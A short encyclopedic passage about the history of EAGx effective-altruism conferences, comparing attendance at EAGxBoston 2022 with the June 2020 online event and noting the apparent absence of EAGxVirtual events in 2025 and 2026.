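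*Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (Keßeler et al., 2026) seems to treat the online conferences as separate from EAGx. It names EAGxBoston 2022, with 935 attendees, as the largest event in the series, though the June 2020 conference had about 500 more.

There is no sign of an EAGxVirtual in 2025 or 2026. In late October 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s list of upcoming conferences, which ran to May 2027, included no online events. CEA had been considering separate online events for newcomers and experienced members in 2026, but it is unclear what became of the idea.
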